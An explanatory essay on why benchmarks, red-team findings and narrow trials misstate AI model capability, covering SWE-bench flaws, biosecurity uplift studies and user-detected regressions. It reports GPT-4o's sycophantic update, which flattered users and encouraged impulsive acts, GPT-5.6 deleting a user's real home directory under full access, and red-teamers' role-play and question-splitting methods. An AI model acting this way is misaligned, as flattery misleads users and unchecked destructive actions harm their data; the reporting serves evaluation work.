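| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 17.2% | 4.1% |

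The best models have clearly improved on these tasks. Between versions 5.1 and 5.2, Claude Fable's strict score rose from 50% to 74%, and between versions 6 and 6.2, GPT Astra's rose from 83% to 92%. About three-quarters of the remaining wrong answers involve misreading an image. The older fault with altered puzzles still occurs, but less often. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a question instead of the one in the prompt, or answered as if a false premise were true.

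The scores don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one of several models from earlier in 2026 had failed. On the original prompt in each family, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, and 12 of the 18 models beat that figure on a single attempt at the whole set. People weren't tested on getting 16 in a row. If they made mistakes independently at that rate, they would manage it about 21% of the time, but real mistakes would probably cluster, which would make the true figure higher. The models' failures surprise people more for occurring in unexpected places than for being frequent.

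The best models have become more even across categories by one measure and less even by another. GPT-6 Astra's strict scores in the benchmark's four categories ranged from 73.9% to 92.5%, and GPT-6.2 Astra's from 88.9% to 98.3%, so the gap between best and worst fell from about 19 percentage points to 9. But the older model failed about 3.5 times as often in its worst category as in its best, and the newer one about 6.5 times as often. These ratios are rough because some categories contain only a few families, but they don't suggest that progress has spread failures more evenly across categories.

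Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, offers a theory of why this might happen. He compares a model's knowledge to a bridge whose spans are alternately two and eight metres long. The average span is five metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long, weak spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. Adding pylons to cut the spans to one and four metres makes the whole bridge safer, but she still spends 80% of her walk on the longer ones. The theory assumes that improvements shorten all the spans in proportion and that users' tasks fall evenly along the bridge. Developers may well work on the longest spans first, in which case unevenness would shrink faster than in the theory.

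Differences between whole occupations are more modest. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers gave more than 60,000 ratings to the output of 41 models on over 6,000 work tasks. The share of answers that a manager would accept without edits was lowest in legal work, at 49.8%, and highest in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69.0%. The success rate was only about 7 percentage points lower on tasks that took people ten times as long. This is good evidence against the idea that models succeed in a few fields and fail in the rest. But the figures probably understate how uneven any one model is, because they average over many models and each occupational group contains many tasks. The study also left out tasks on which GPT-4 predicted a time saving of less than 10%, and models presumably do worst on these.

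### What people and models find difficult

If models and people found the same things hard, users could predict failures by asking what they themselves would struggle with. Within one kind of task, this often works. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 problems about finding the best explanation for something. Across the problems, the share of people who were right and the share of models that were right had a correlation of 0.67. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell in perfect step, and 0 that they were unrelated.)

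Models sometimes fail items that most people solve, and solve items that people get wrong. In a word-finding puzzle, more than 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa", while models missed them over 92% of the time, according to *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). On Dutch word puzzles, *The Shared Word* (2026) found that models generally did better on items that more people solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 72.5% of the 43 items on which all three human judgements were wrong.

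Across different kinds of task, human and model accuracy can be uncorrelated or even negatively correlated. Kelly and colleagues compared the two across 19 categories and found a correlation of −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, but found it easy to count objects and read text in images, which were among the models' weakest categories.

Some of that reversal may come from how the team built the benchmark, since every prompt had to make some model fail. In categories where models are strong, the writers would have needed trickier prompts, which people would also find harder. This could produce a negative correlation even if people and models initially found broadly the same things difficult. The result is still a reason not to use one's own sense of difficulty to predict whether a model will struggle more with, say, a logic puzzle or a photograph.

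### The general factor in benchmark scores

There is strong evidence that results in one domain do help predict results in another. In comparisons of many models, those that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the rest. Epoch AI ranked models on each of a set of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

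Researchers can also look for a general factor, a single number per model that accounts for as much as possible of the variation in scores between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance, more than the general factor usually does in people. On this evidence, a model that is good at chemistry is probably good at law too.

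Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing models of very different ages. A model from 2019 will lose to one from 2025 on almost any test, so including both raises every correlation, as Epoch AI warns. The higher correlation is little help to a user choosing between two models released in the same month. Krakauer split models by period and found that the first component's share of the variance in four benchmarks was 92% in 2023 and early 2024, then fell to 64% after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The fall is consistent with models becoming more specialised, but the last period contains only four models, so it could be due to chance.

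Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a general factor accounted for about half the variance in its dataset. The next component, which was only borderline significant, separated models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. The models at the agentic extreme were all versions of Claude.

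The article distinguishes two explanations for the general factor. It could be "deep", meaning that one underlying ability improves performance on everything, or "contingent", meaning that the abilities are separate and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case, but the difference matters to the chemist. If the factor is deep, a better model should also be better at membrane proteins, even if nobody at the company has thought about them. If it is contingent, progress on membrane proteins depends on somebody having worked on them. Epoch AI considers the Claude pattern slight evidence for the contingent view but leaves the question open.

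### Good at ranking, poor at finding weaknesses

Scores on two benchmarks can be highly correlated even when models do much better in one domain than in the other. The correlation measures whether models that score higher than others on one benchmark also tend to do so on the other. It doesn't measure how hard each domain is.

| Model | Contract law | Programming | Protein chemistry | Counting objects in photos | Average |
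|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 50% | 15% | 30% | 35% |
| B | 60% | 70% | 25% | 45% | 50% |
| C | 75% | 85% | 35% | 65% | 65% |
| D | 90% | 95% | 45% | 50% | 70% |

The four models rank in the same order on protein chemistry as they do on law, programming and the overall average. The rank correlation between protein chemistry and counting objects is also high, at 0.8. If the chemist tried all four models on enough of her questions to get reliable scores, she would pick the model with the best overall average.

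Now suppose she tries only model D. It gets 45% of her questions right, and she concludes that it is a mediocre model. She cannot tell from this result that D is the best of the four and gets 90% on contract law. If every model's chemistry score were another ten points lower, all the correlations would stay the same, but she would underestimate D even more.

A full ranking on chemistry also wouldn't reveal that model D is worse than model C at counting objects. The general factor predicts that D should be better, and such predictions are usually accurate, but they can't show where a particular model departs from the pattern. In *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 scored seven points higher than GPT-6.1 Terra on reasoning and language, which could be chance, but 41 points lower on vision, a difference too large for chance to explain. Someone who had compared the two only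 on text would have had no reason to expect the gap in vision.

### When a narrow trial does generalise

A narrow trial is a good guide to a model's success rate on similar tasks. It is also a good guide to which of two models is better when their performance differs widely, as with Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Individual failures generalise less well. Kelly and colleagues found that a model's failure on one prompt in a family only weakly predicted failure on the other, nearly identical prompts. Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right in 80.5% of families, and would have done so in 77.4% if its failures on the four prompts had been unrelated. Often the failures were concentrated in one prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions produced few errors. A user who finds a single mistake would therefore do well to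 try a few variations before deciding that the model can't do that kind of task.

The cause of a failure also helps to predict where else the model may fail. If the model gave the wrong answer because it didn't know a fact about one protein, that is no reason to expect errors with contracts. If it misread the bands in a photograph of a gel, the chemist has some reason to worry about charts and diagrams in other fields, since visual errors are common across many tasks. Some evaluators try to make this reasoning systematic by rating what each task requires, as in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). An ordinary user can often guess the cause by reading the answer, but the guess may be wrong, as it was with the tool mix-ups in the chat logs.

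### Asking the model what it can do

A model that could predict which tasks it will fail would need much less testing. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three families to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at giving higher estimates to the tasks they could solve than to the ones they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models showed a trend of improvement.

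The researchers also tested whether experience helped. They offered each model nine jobs in a row, paying a dollar for each success and charging a dollar for each failure. They chose the jobs so that the model could do about half of them, which meant that accepting every job would earn nothing on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to turn down about half of the jobs and began to make money. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing. Even the models that became more selective kept overestimating their chances after seeing their own failures. In a third experiment, on longer programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

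The study's newest models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now about a year old. In the first two experiments, the researchers also switched reasoning off so that a model couldn't solve the task before estimating its chances. Models might do better if they can think first, but on the longer tasks, where the researchers allowed some reasoning, the reasoning models predicted their success no better than the others.

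In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of graduate economics problems without solving them. Their ratings correlated only weakly with their success (−0.185), accounting for about 3% of the variation in results. The models could recognise the hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest were nearly useless.

Signs of doubt in the answer itself might help more, but they vary by company. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases where they failed prompts in *Humanity's First Exam*, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues didn't check how often the same models hedged when they were right, so it isn't clear whether the doubt is a useful warning or just the models' usual style.

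The chemist can easily check this for her own questions by asking the model to estimate its chance of success before it answers each one, then comparing the estimates with her marks. If the estimate is 90% every time and two out of ten answers are right, she knows not to trust the model's estimates about membrane proteins. She would have to repeat the check for contract law.

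## Where benchmarks and red-team exercises misstate performance in a specialism

The chemist can be right about membrane proteins even if the model earned its high chemistry score fairly. The score measures how well the model did on certain questions under certain rules. To infer from it how the model would do in a laboratory like hers, she has to rely on the test's construct validity, which is how well it measures the ability its makers say it measures.

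Evaluators often don't examine whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers defined the ability they meant to test, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The percentages are approximate because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately. The review covers papers only up to 2024.

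### Tasks that a machine can mark

Testing a model on thousands of questions takes little work only if a program can mark the answers. Bean and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed marked at least some answers by looking for an exact match, and 41% used no other method. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. A machine-marked question about which of four detergents suits a given protein is much easier to write than one about what to do when the protein clumps overnight for no obvious reason, though a chemist may spend more of her week on the second problem.

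About one benchmark in eight took all its tasks from whatever dataset was readily available. This can skew a test in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators, where the numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A good score on that exam doesn't show that a model can handle more awkward numbers.

Programming offers the best measurement of what automatic marking leaves out. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model gets the report and the code as it stood at the time and writes a fix, which passes or fails automatic tests. In the real projects, maintainers decide whether to accept a fix, and they consider more than whether it passes the tests.

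Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 fixes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix. Most of the fixes had passed the tests, but the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those because they were badly written, broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of a set of human fixes that the projects had already adopted. After an adjustment for this strictness, the models' success rate was still 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests.

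The models had one attempt and got no feedback, so they could probably have corrected some of the rejected fixes if they had been allowed to revise them. But a programmer who complained in 2025 that a model with an excellent score wrote code she couldn't use may well have been right. The developers in METR's first trial used models from the same period and spent part of their time cleaning up the AI's code.

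*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. The agents received everything the laboratory knew at the time and had to say what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

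The 41% isn't a success rate for laboratory work in general, because Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that a model passed too easily, and the criteria come from the laboratory's decisions, which may not have been the only sensible ones. Still, a working scientist could easily notice the pattern, while an exam could fail to reveal it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* gives a related reason for introducing its benchmark of 100 routine tasks. Earlier tests use charts and images that scientists had selected for publication, while everyday laboratory work includes failed experiments and ambiguous images.

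### Faulty marking and leaked answers

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to repair an older benchmark. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, three to each, and OpenAI kept 500. For the next year and a half, companies routinely quoted their scores on it when they released a model. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores and advised other developers to do the same.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a function name that appeared nowhere in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't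 specify.

About 82 problems in *SWE-bench Verified*, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that solved all the sound problems and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had almost no room left to show real improvement. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. Its page on the benchmark now labels it "Flawed".

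The maintainers' review found less fault with the tests than OpenAI's audit did. The maintainers looked at failed fixes for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a fix they would have accepted. One reason for the difference is that OpenAI audited the problems on which its model did worst, where faulty tests should be most common. The maintainers also applied a higher standard, since a fix can work and still be too messy to accept. Together, the two reviews suggest that the score understated how often models could make the code work on the hardest problems and overstated how often maintainers would accept the result.

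The audit also found contamination, which means that test questions or answers were in a model's training data. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and got each to reproduce details of some problems or fixes that could only have come from training.

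Contamination is a particularly good reason for a specialist to trust her own results. A benchmark may include problems the model has memorised, and its scores on those don't indicate how it will do on hers. If a chemist takes her questions from unpublished work, no model can have been trained on the answers.

Faulty marking can raise a benchmark score as well as lower it. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A second audit then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If both figures are right, the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. That is possible because some tests checked too little and accepted incomplete fixes. In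 other tasks, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement.

### Practice at the format

A model can get used to a type of test without having seen the questions. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) argues that this happens routinely, because customers choose models by their benchmark scores and developers respond by training on tasks in the same format. In this account, a model then improves faster at fixing a reported bug in a public project than at building a feature from a company's internal libraries. This is an opinion piece without measurements, and scores alone cannot distinguish the effect of practising a format from general improvement.

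There is better evidence that format affects results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Two tests of the same ability should rank models more similarly than two tests of different abilities, but among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. The formats were multiple choice, short answers that had to match a label, and free answers that a language model marked.

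How evaluators present a question can also change how models rank. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with an earlier project's on the 14 benchmarks that both had used. The rankings had a correlation of 0.74 on ten of them, but only 0.25 on the other four, where models had to write an answer that matched a label exactly. The lower correlation was probably because the earlier project had shown the models worked examples before each question. Only three models appeared in both projects, so these correlations are rough.

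Benchmarks sometimes don't measure what their names suggest. BBQ is a benchmark for social bias, and companies often report its accuracy score. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John go to the gym and must answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that ranking models by BBQ accuracy gave results closer to rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. An employment lawyer who found a high-scoring model biased would have no reason to think its score proved her wrong.

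This means that a model could gain points by getting better at multiple choice, which would be of little use to the chemist. It doesn't prove that any developer trained a model for a particular test format.

### What users leave out

Benchmarks usually give the model a complete problem and nothing else, while a real workplace has much more context. Microsoft lists a team's private code, conventions and instruction files, and all the add-ons that divide the model's attention. The chemist has her notebooks and her memory of what went wrong last month. Whether the model gets any of this depends on the user, and people can be bad at knowing what to pass on.

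For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the UK and asked them to imagine that a medical problem had come up at home. Each person worked through up to two of ten written scenarios. For each one, they chose a course of action on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had supplied lists of relevant conditions.

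The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better at choosing an action than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

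The transcripts show where the information was lost. This table gives the share of cases in which each model mentioned at least one relevant condition.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Much of the drop between the rows comes from what people told the model. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the first message left out important information. In seven of those, the person added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

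People then left out more information when they wrote their answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. People listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were right, barely better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. Bean and colleagues conclude that the interaction failed, since the models had the medical knowledge and the people knew the symptoms.

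An ordinary benchmark would not have revealed this. The researchers scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and the scores had little relation to how well people did with the models. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored under 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard.

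These models are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for details a patient has left out. Participants also worked from a script, and someone with a real headache might describe it more or less fully. But the study shows how two people can honestly disagree about the same model. A doctor who tries it will mention the symptoms that matter and recognise the right suggestion, so her experience will be closer to the first row of the table than her patients' will.

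### What a red-team finding establishes

Developers need biologists to red-team a model for biological harm, because a lay tester couldn't tell a dangerous answer from a fluent wrong one. Few people qualify, so the groups are small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A 2024 study had 15 red-team cells, and Anthropic's trial of Claude 3 had 30 experts. Neither found a significant benefit from the model.

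Red-teamers adapt as they go, for instance by giving the model a role or splitting a question into innocent parts. This makes them good at finding failures, but it also makes the failures hard to count, because each prompt depends on what has already worked. A benchmark's questions stay the same whatever the model does, so the share the model fails has a clear meaning.

OpenAI's search for contamination in SWE-bench Verified was an automated version of this. For each problem, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the correct fix and the tests, and allowed it 15 turns to get another model to reveal what it remembered. GPT-5 could change the other model's instructions, write the opening words of its reply, and try a new approach after each turn. A separate model rated how much each reply gave away. OpenAI published striking examples from all three models it probed, but not how often they occurred.

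If a model revealed something striking in only one turn in a thousand, and the turns were independent, OpenAI would expect seven or eight striking examples in 7,500 turns (500 problems with 15 turns each). The chance of finding none would be less than one in a thousand. A model that had memorised half the benchmark would also produce striking examples, so they prove that contamination happened but can't show whether it affected a handful of problems or hundreds. OpenAI's other evidence, such as the 31 nearly impossible problems that GPT-5.2 solved, is more informative about the effect on scores.

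A biologist might get a dangerous answer from a model after an afternoon of trying. If she reports how many attempts she made, readers can estimate how often such attempts succeed for her, but not how often an ordinary user would see such an answer, because ordinary users don't write her prompts. For some harms this hardly matters, since one success could be enough. It matters more if someone cites the finding as evidence that the model is generally unsafe or generally good at biology.

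### Biology on the screen and at the bench

Much of an expert's success with a model may be due to the expert. Exam-style tests have a similar weakness, because experts write the questions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology, the leading reasoning model outscored 94% of expert virologists. That result doesn't show what a beginner could do with the model. Two experiments published in February 2026 were designed to measure this directly.

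In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. In one condition participants could use several leading models of mid-2025, and in the other they had only the internet. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 47 participants with a scientific or technical background to one condition, while the other ten alternated between the two.

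The headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. The share of right answers rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests the experts took, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49%, while novices with models scored 25%. As in the medical study, the final answers left out some of what the models could get right.

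*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models. Participants had eight weeks to work on five tasks that represented parts of the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used a model. The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks.

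| Result | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| On-screen problems answered correctly (Zhang and colleagues) | About 5% | Just over 17% |
| Laboratory: cell culture task completed (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Laboratory: core sequence completed (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with models and five without. The researchers had planned for far higher rates, about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds, so its failure to find a significant difference is weak evidence that there was none. Other results point to a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people reached the step in the group with models. A pooled analysis estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible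 range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to think that the models helped them less, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate how much models help novices because novices can't phrase the right question or spot a wrong answer. Many people drew a simpler conclusion from the trial, that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire only through hands-on practice. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this explanation against the participants' conversations and notebooks.

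Rodriguez and colleagues looked at a step in one task that participants could complete entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as getting it right, but according to the participants' notebooks, only 29 went on to use a combination that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded at the bench, which is 41% of the 29 but 21% of the 56. So part of what looked like a lack of manual skill was bad advice from the models. The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so 41% is probably too high for the whole group. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial probably understates how much current models would help.

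Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a later, much smaller trial of a newer model. Twenty people used either the company's own model or a rival, Kimi K3, to plan work with a dangerous virus, but did no laboratory work. The result was not statistically significant, and one participant was an outlier. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices, but a trial of 20 people can't support that because it would probably miss all but a very large effect.

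The chemist is neither a novice nor a virologist, so none of these results applies directly to her. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers. If so, a model that helped the beginners in Hong's trial only a little might help her a good deal.

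### What a ranking can still show

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book about benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress despite these faults.

Part of the answer may be that a benchmark can rank methods correctly even when its scores are wrong. In 2012, a neural network easily beat its rivals at classifying pictures in the ImageNet benchmark, and interest in deep learning took off. Researchers needed to know which method was better, so the network's error rate didn't have to be the same on other pictures.

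A fault in a benchmark can change the ranking of models if it affects some more than others. Suppose that model A can solve 70% of a set of problems and model B 60%. If faulty tests reject a fifth of each model's correct solutions, the models will score 56% and 48%. Both scores are wrong, but A is still ahead. Now suppose that the tests are fine but B has memorised the answers to 30% of the problems it can't solve. It will score 72% and overtake A. Faulty marking often affects all the models alike, while contamination and practice at a format can easily help some more than others.

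The results from Desai and colleagues fit the general factor in benchmark scores. Reasoning tests and knowledge tests agreed with each other about as closely as tests of the same kind did, both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. Desai and colleagues treat the agreement as a problem because it suggests the tests don't measure separate abilities. But it helps someone who only wants to know which model is stronger, because the choice of test matters less.

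Models with similar scores may rank differently once people use them. In the medical study, Command R+ did worst of the three models when given the full scenario and best in conversation with participants, though the gaps in conversation were small enough to be due to chance. A ranking can also miss differences between models. The maintainers who reviewed code found GPT-5's fixes substantially worse in quality than those of the Claude models, a difference that tests that only check whether code works would not have shown.

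In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, safety rankings varied with the choice of benchmark. Rankings can differ even between tests with the same label. Desai and colleagues found this for tests of refusal, bias and the ability to detect unsafe content, and some of the correlations were negative. Safety may have more parts than one test can cover, so tests can disagree without being badly made.

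## When user reports catch what tests miss

The chemist may one day feel that a model she has used for months has got worse. This is a narrower claim than her verdict on the model as a whole, because she is only comparing how it does the same kind of work now and in the past. It therefore doesn't matter whether her work on membrane proteins resembles other tasks. In three documented cases since 2025, users noticed a change like this that a company's tests had missed.

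### The update that felt slightly off

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

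*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the update passed review. OpenAI's offline evaluations, fixed tests of the model's personality and of skills such as mathematics and coding, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, which it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and the release process included no test for it. OpenAI launched the update because of the good results, a decision it later called wrong.

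The A/B test also measured users' opinions, but people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which probably made the flattery worse. The expert testers were comparing the model with a written description of how it should behave, so they were better placed to notice flattery than the people receiving it.

OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to judge whether the company should have listened to them about this one. If they feel uneasy about half of all updates, their unease about this one was weak evidence. OpenAI has nevertheless promised to block releases on this kind of evidence, even when the A/B results are good.

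### Three faults on the servers

In early August 2025, some users began to report that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic found the first reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It started investigating in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes the three separate faults the company found.

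The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for longer inputs. According to Anthropic, it affected 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second corrupted the output of some servers, so that Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. The third was a compiler fault that sometimes excluded the most likely next word from a model's options. InfoQ (2025) reports that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

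The misrouting was "sticky", meaning that once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had a bad week while others noticed nothing, and the two groups could give accurate but contradictory accounts.

In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic explained that its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The small share of affected requests would also have made the decline hard to detect. In a test of 500 questions, a fault that affects 0.8% of requests changes about four answers. Even if all four go from right to wrong, the score falls by less than one percentage point, while the standard error of a score near 50% is more than two points. Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as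 feedback.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Complaints about Claude Code grew through March and April 2026. Some users cancelled their subscriptions, and Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentioned a theory that the tool hadn't declined and people had simply become used to a product that once seemed magical. A week later, Anthropic confirmed in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that three of its own changes had made the tool worse.

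On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the tool sometimes thought for so long that it seemed frozen. On 26 March, it introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the tool clear it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. On 16 April, Anthropic instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final answer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations during the investigation, one of them showed a 3% drop.

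Neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first, but the reasons differed:

| Problem | Why testing didn't prevent it | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | The release process had no test for it | 24–28 April 2025 |
| Claude: misrouted requests | The fault affected few requests at first, and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes | 5 August–4 September 2025 |
| Claude Code: lower effort | Tests showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed | 4 March–7 April 2026 |
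| Claude Code: lost reasoning | It needed an idle session, and two internal experiments hid it from staff | 26 March–10 April 2026 |
| Claude Code: length limits | The first set of tests was too narrow | 16–20 April 2026 |

The problem with the lower effort setting was more a disagreement about priorities than a failure of measurement. Anthropic's tests had found the loss it caused, but many users cared about it more than the company expected.

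Users were better at noticing the decline than at explaining it. Many suspected Anthropic of weakening the model to save computing power, which the company denied. Willison pointed out that the faults were in the harness, not the models.

### Why users find rare faults

Suppose a fault occurs in one session in 10,000. A test of 500 sessions has a 95% chance of missing it, but a million ordinary sessions will include about 100 cases. Some faults are even harder to find by testing. The caching bug affected sessions that had been left idle for an hour, which an automated test wouldn't normally do, so Anthropic could have run ten times as many ordinary tests without triggering it.

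Faults can also depend on several conditions at once. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted people's files. According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), the deletions happened most often when the user had given the coding tool full access to the computer without the usual protections, and the model then tried to redefine the home directory as a temporary folder and deleted the real one by mistake. Few evaluators would think to test that combination, but with enough users, someone will encounter it.

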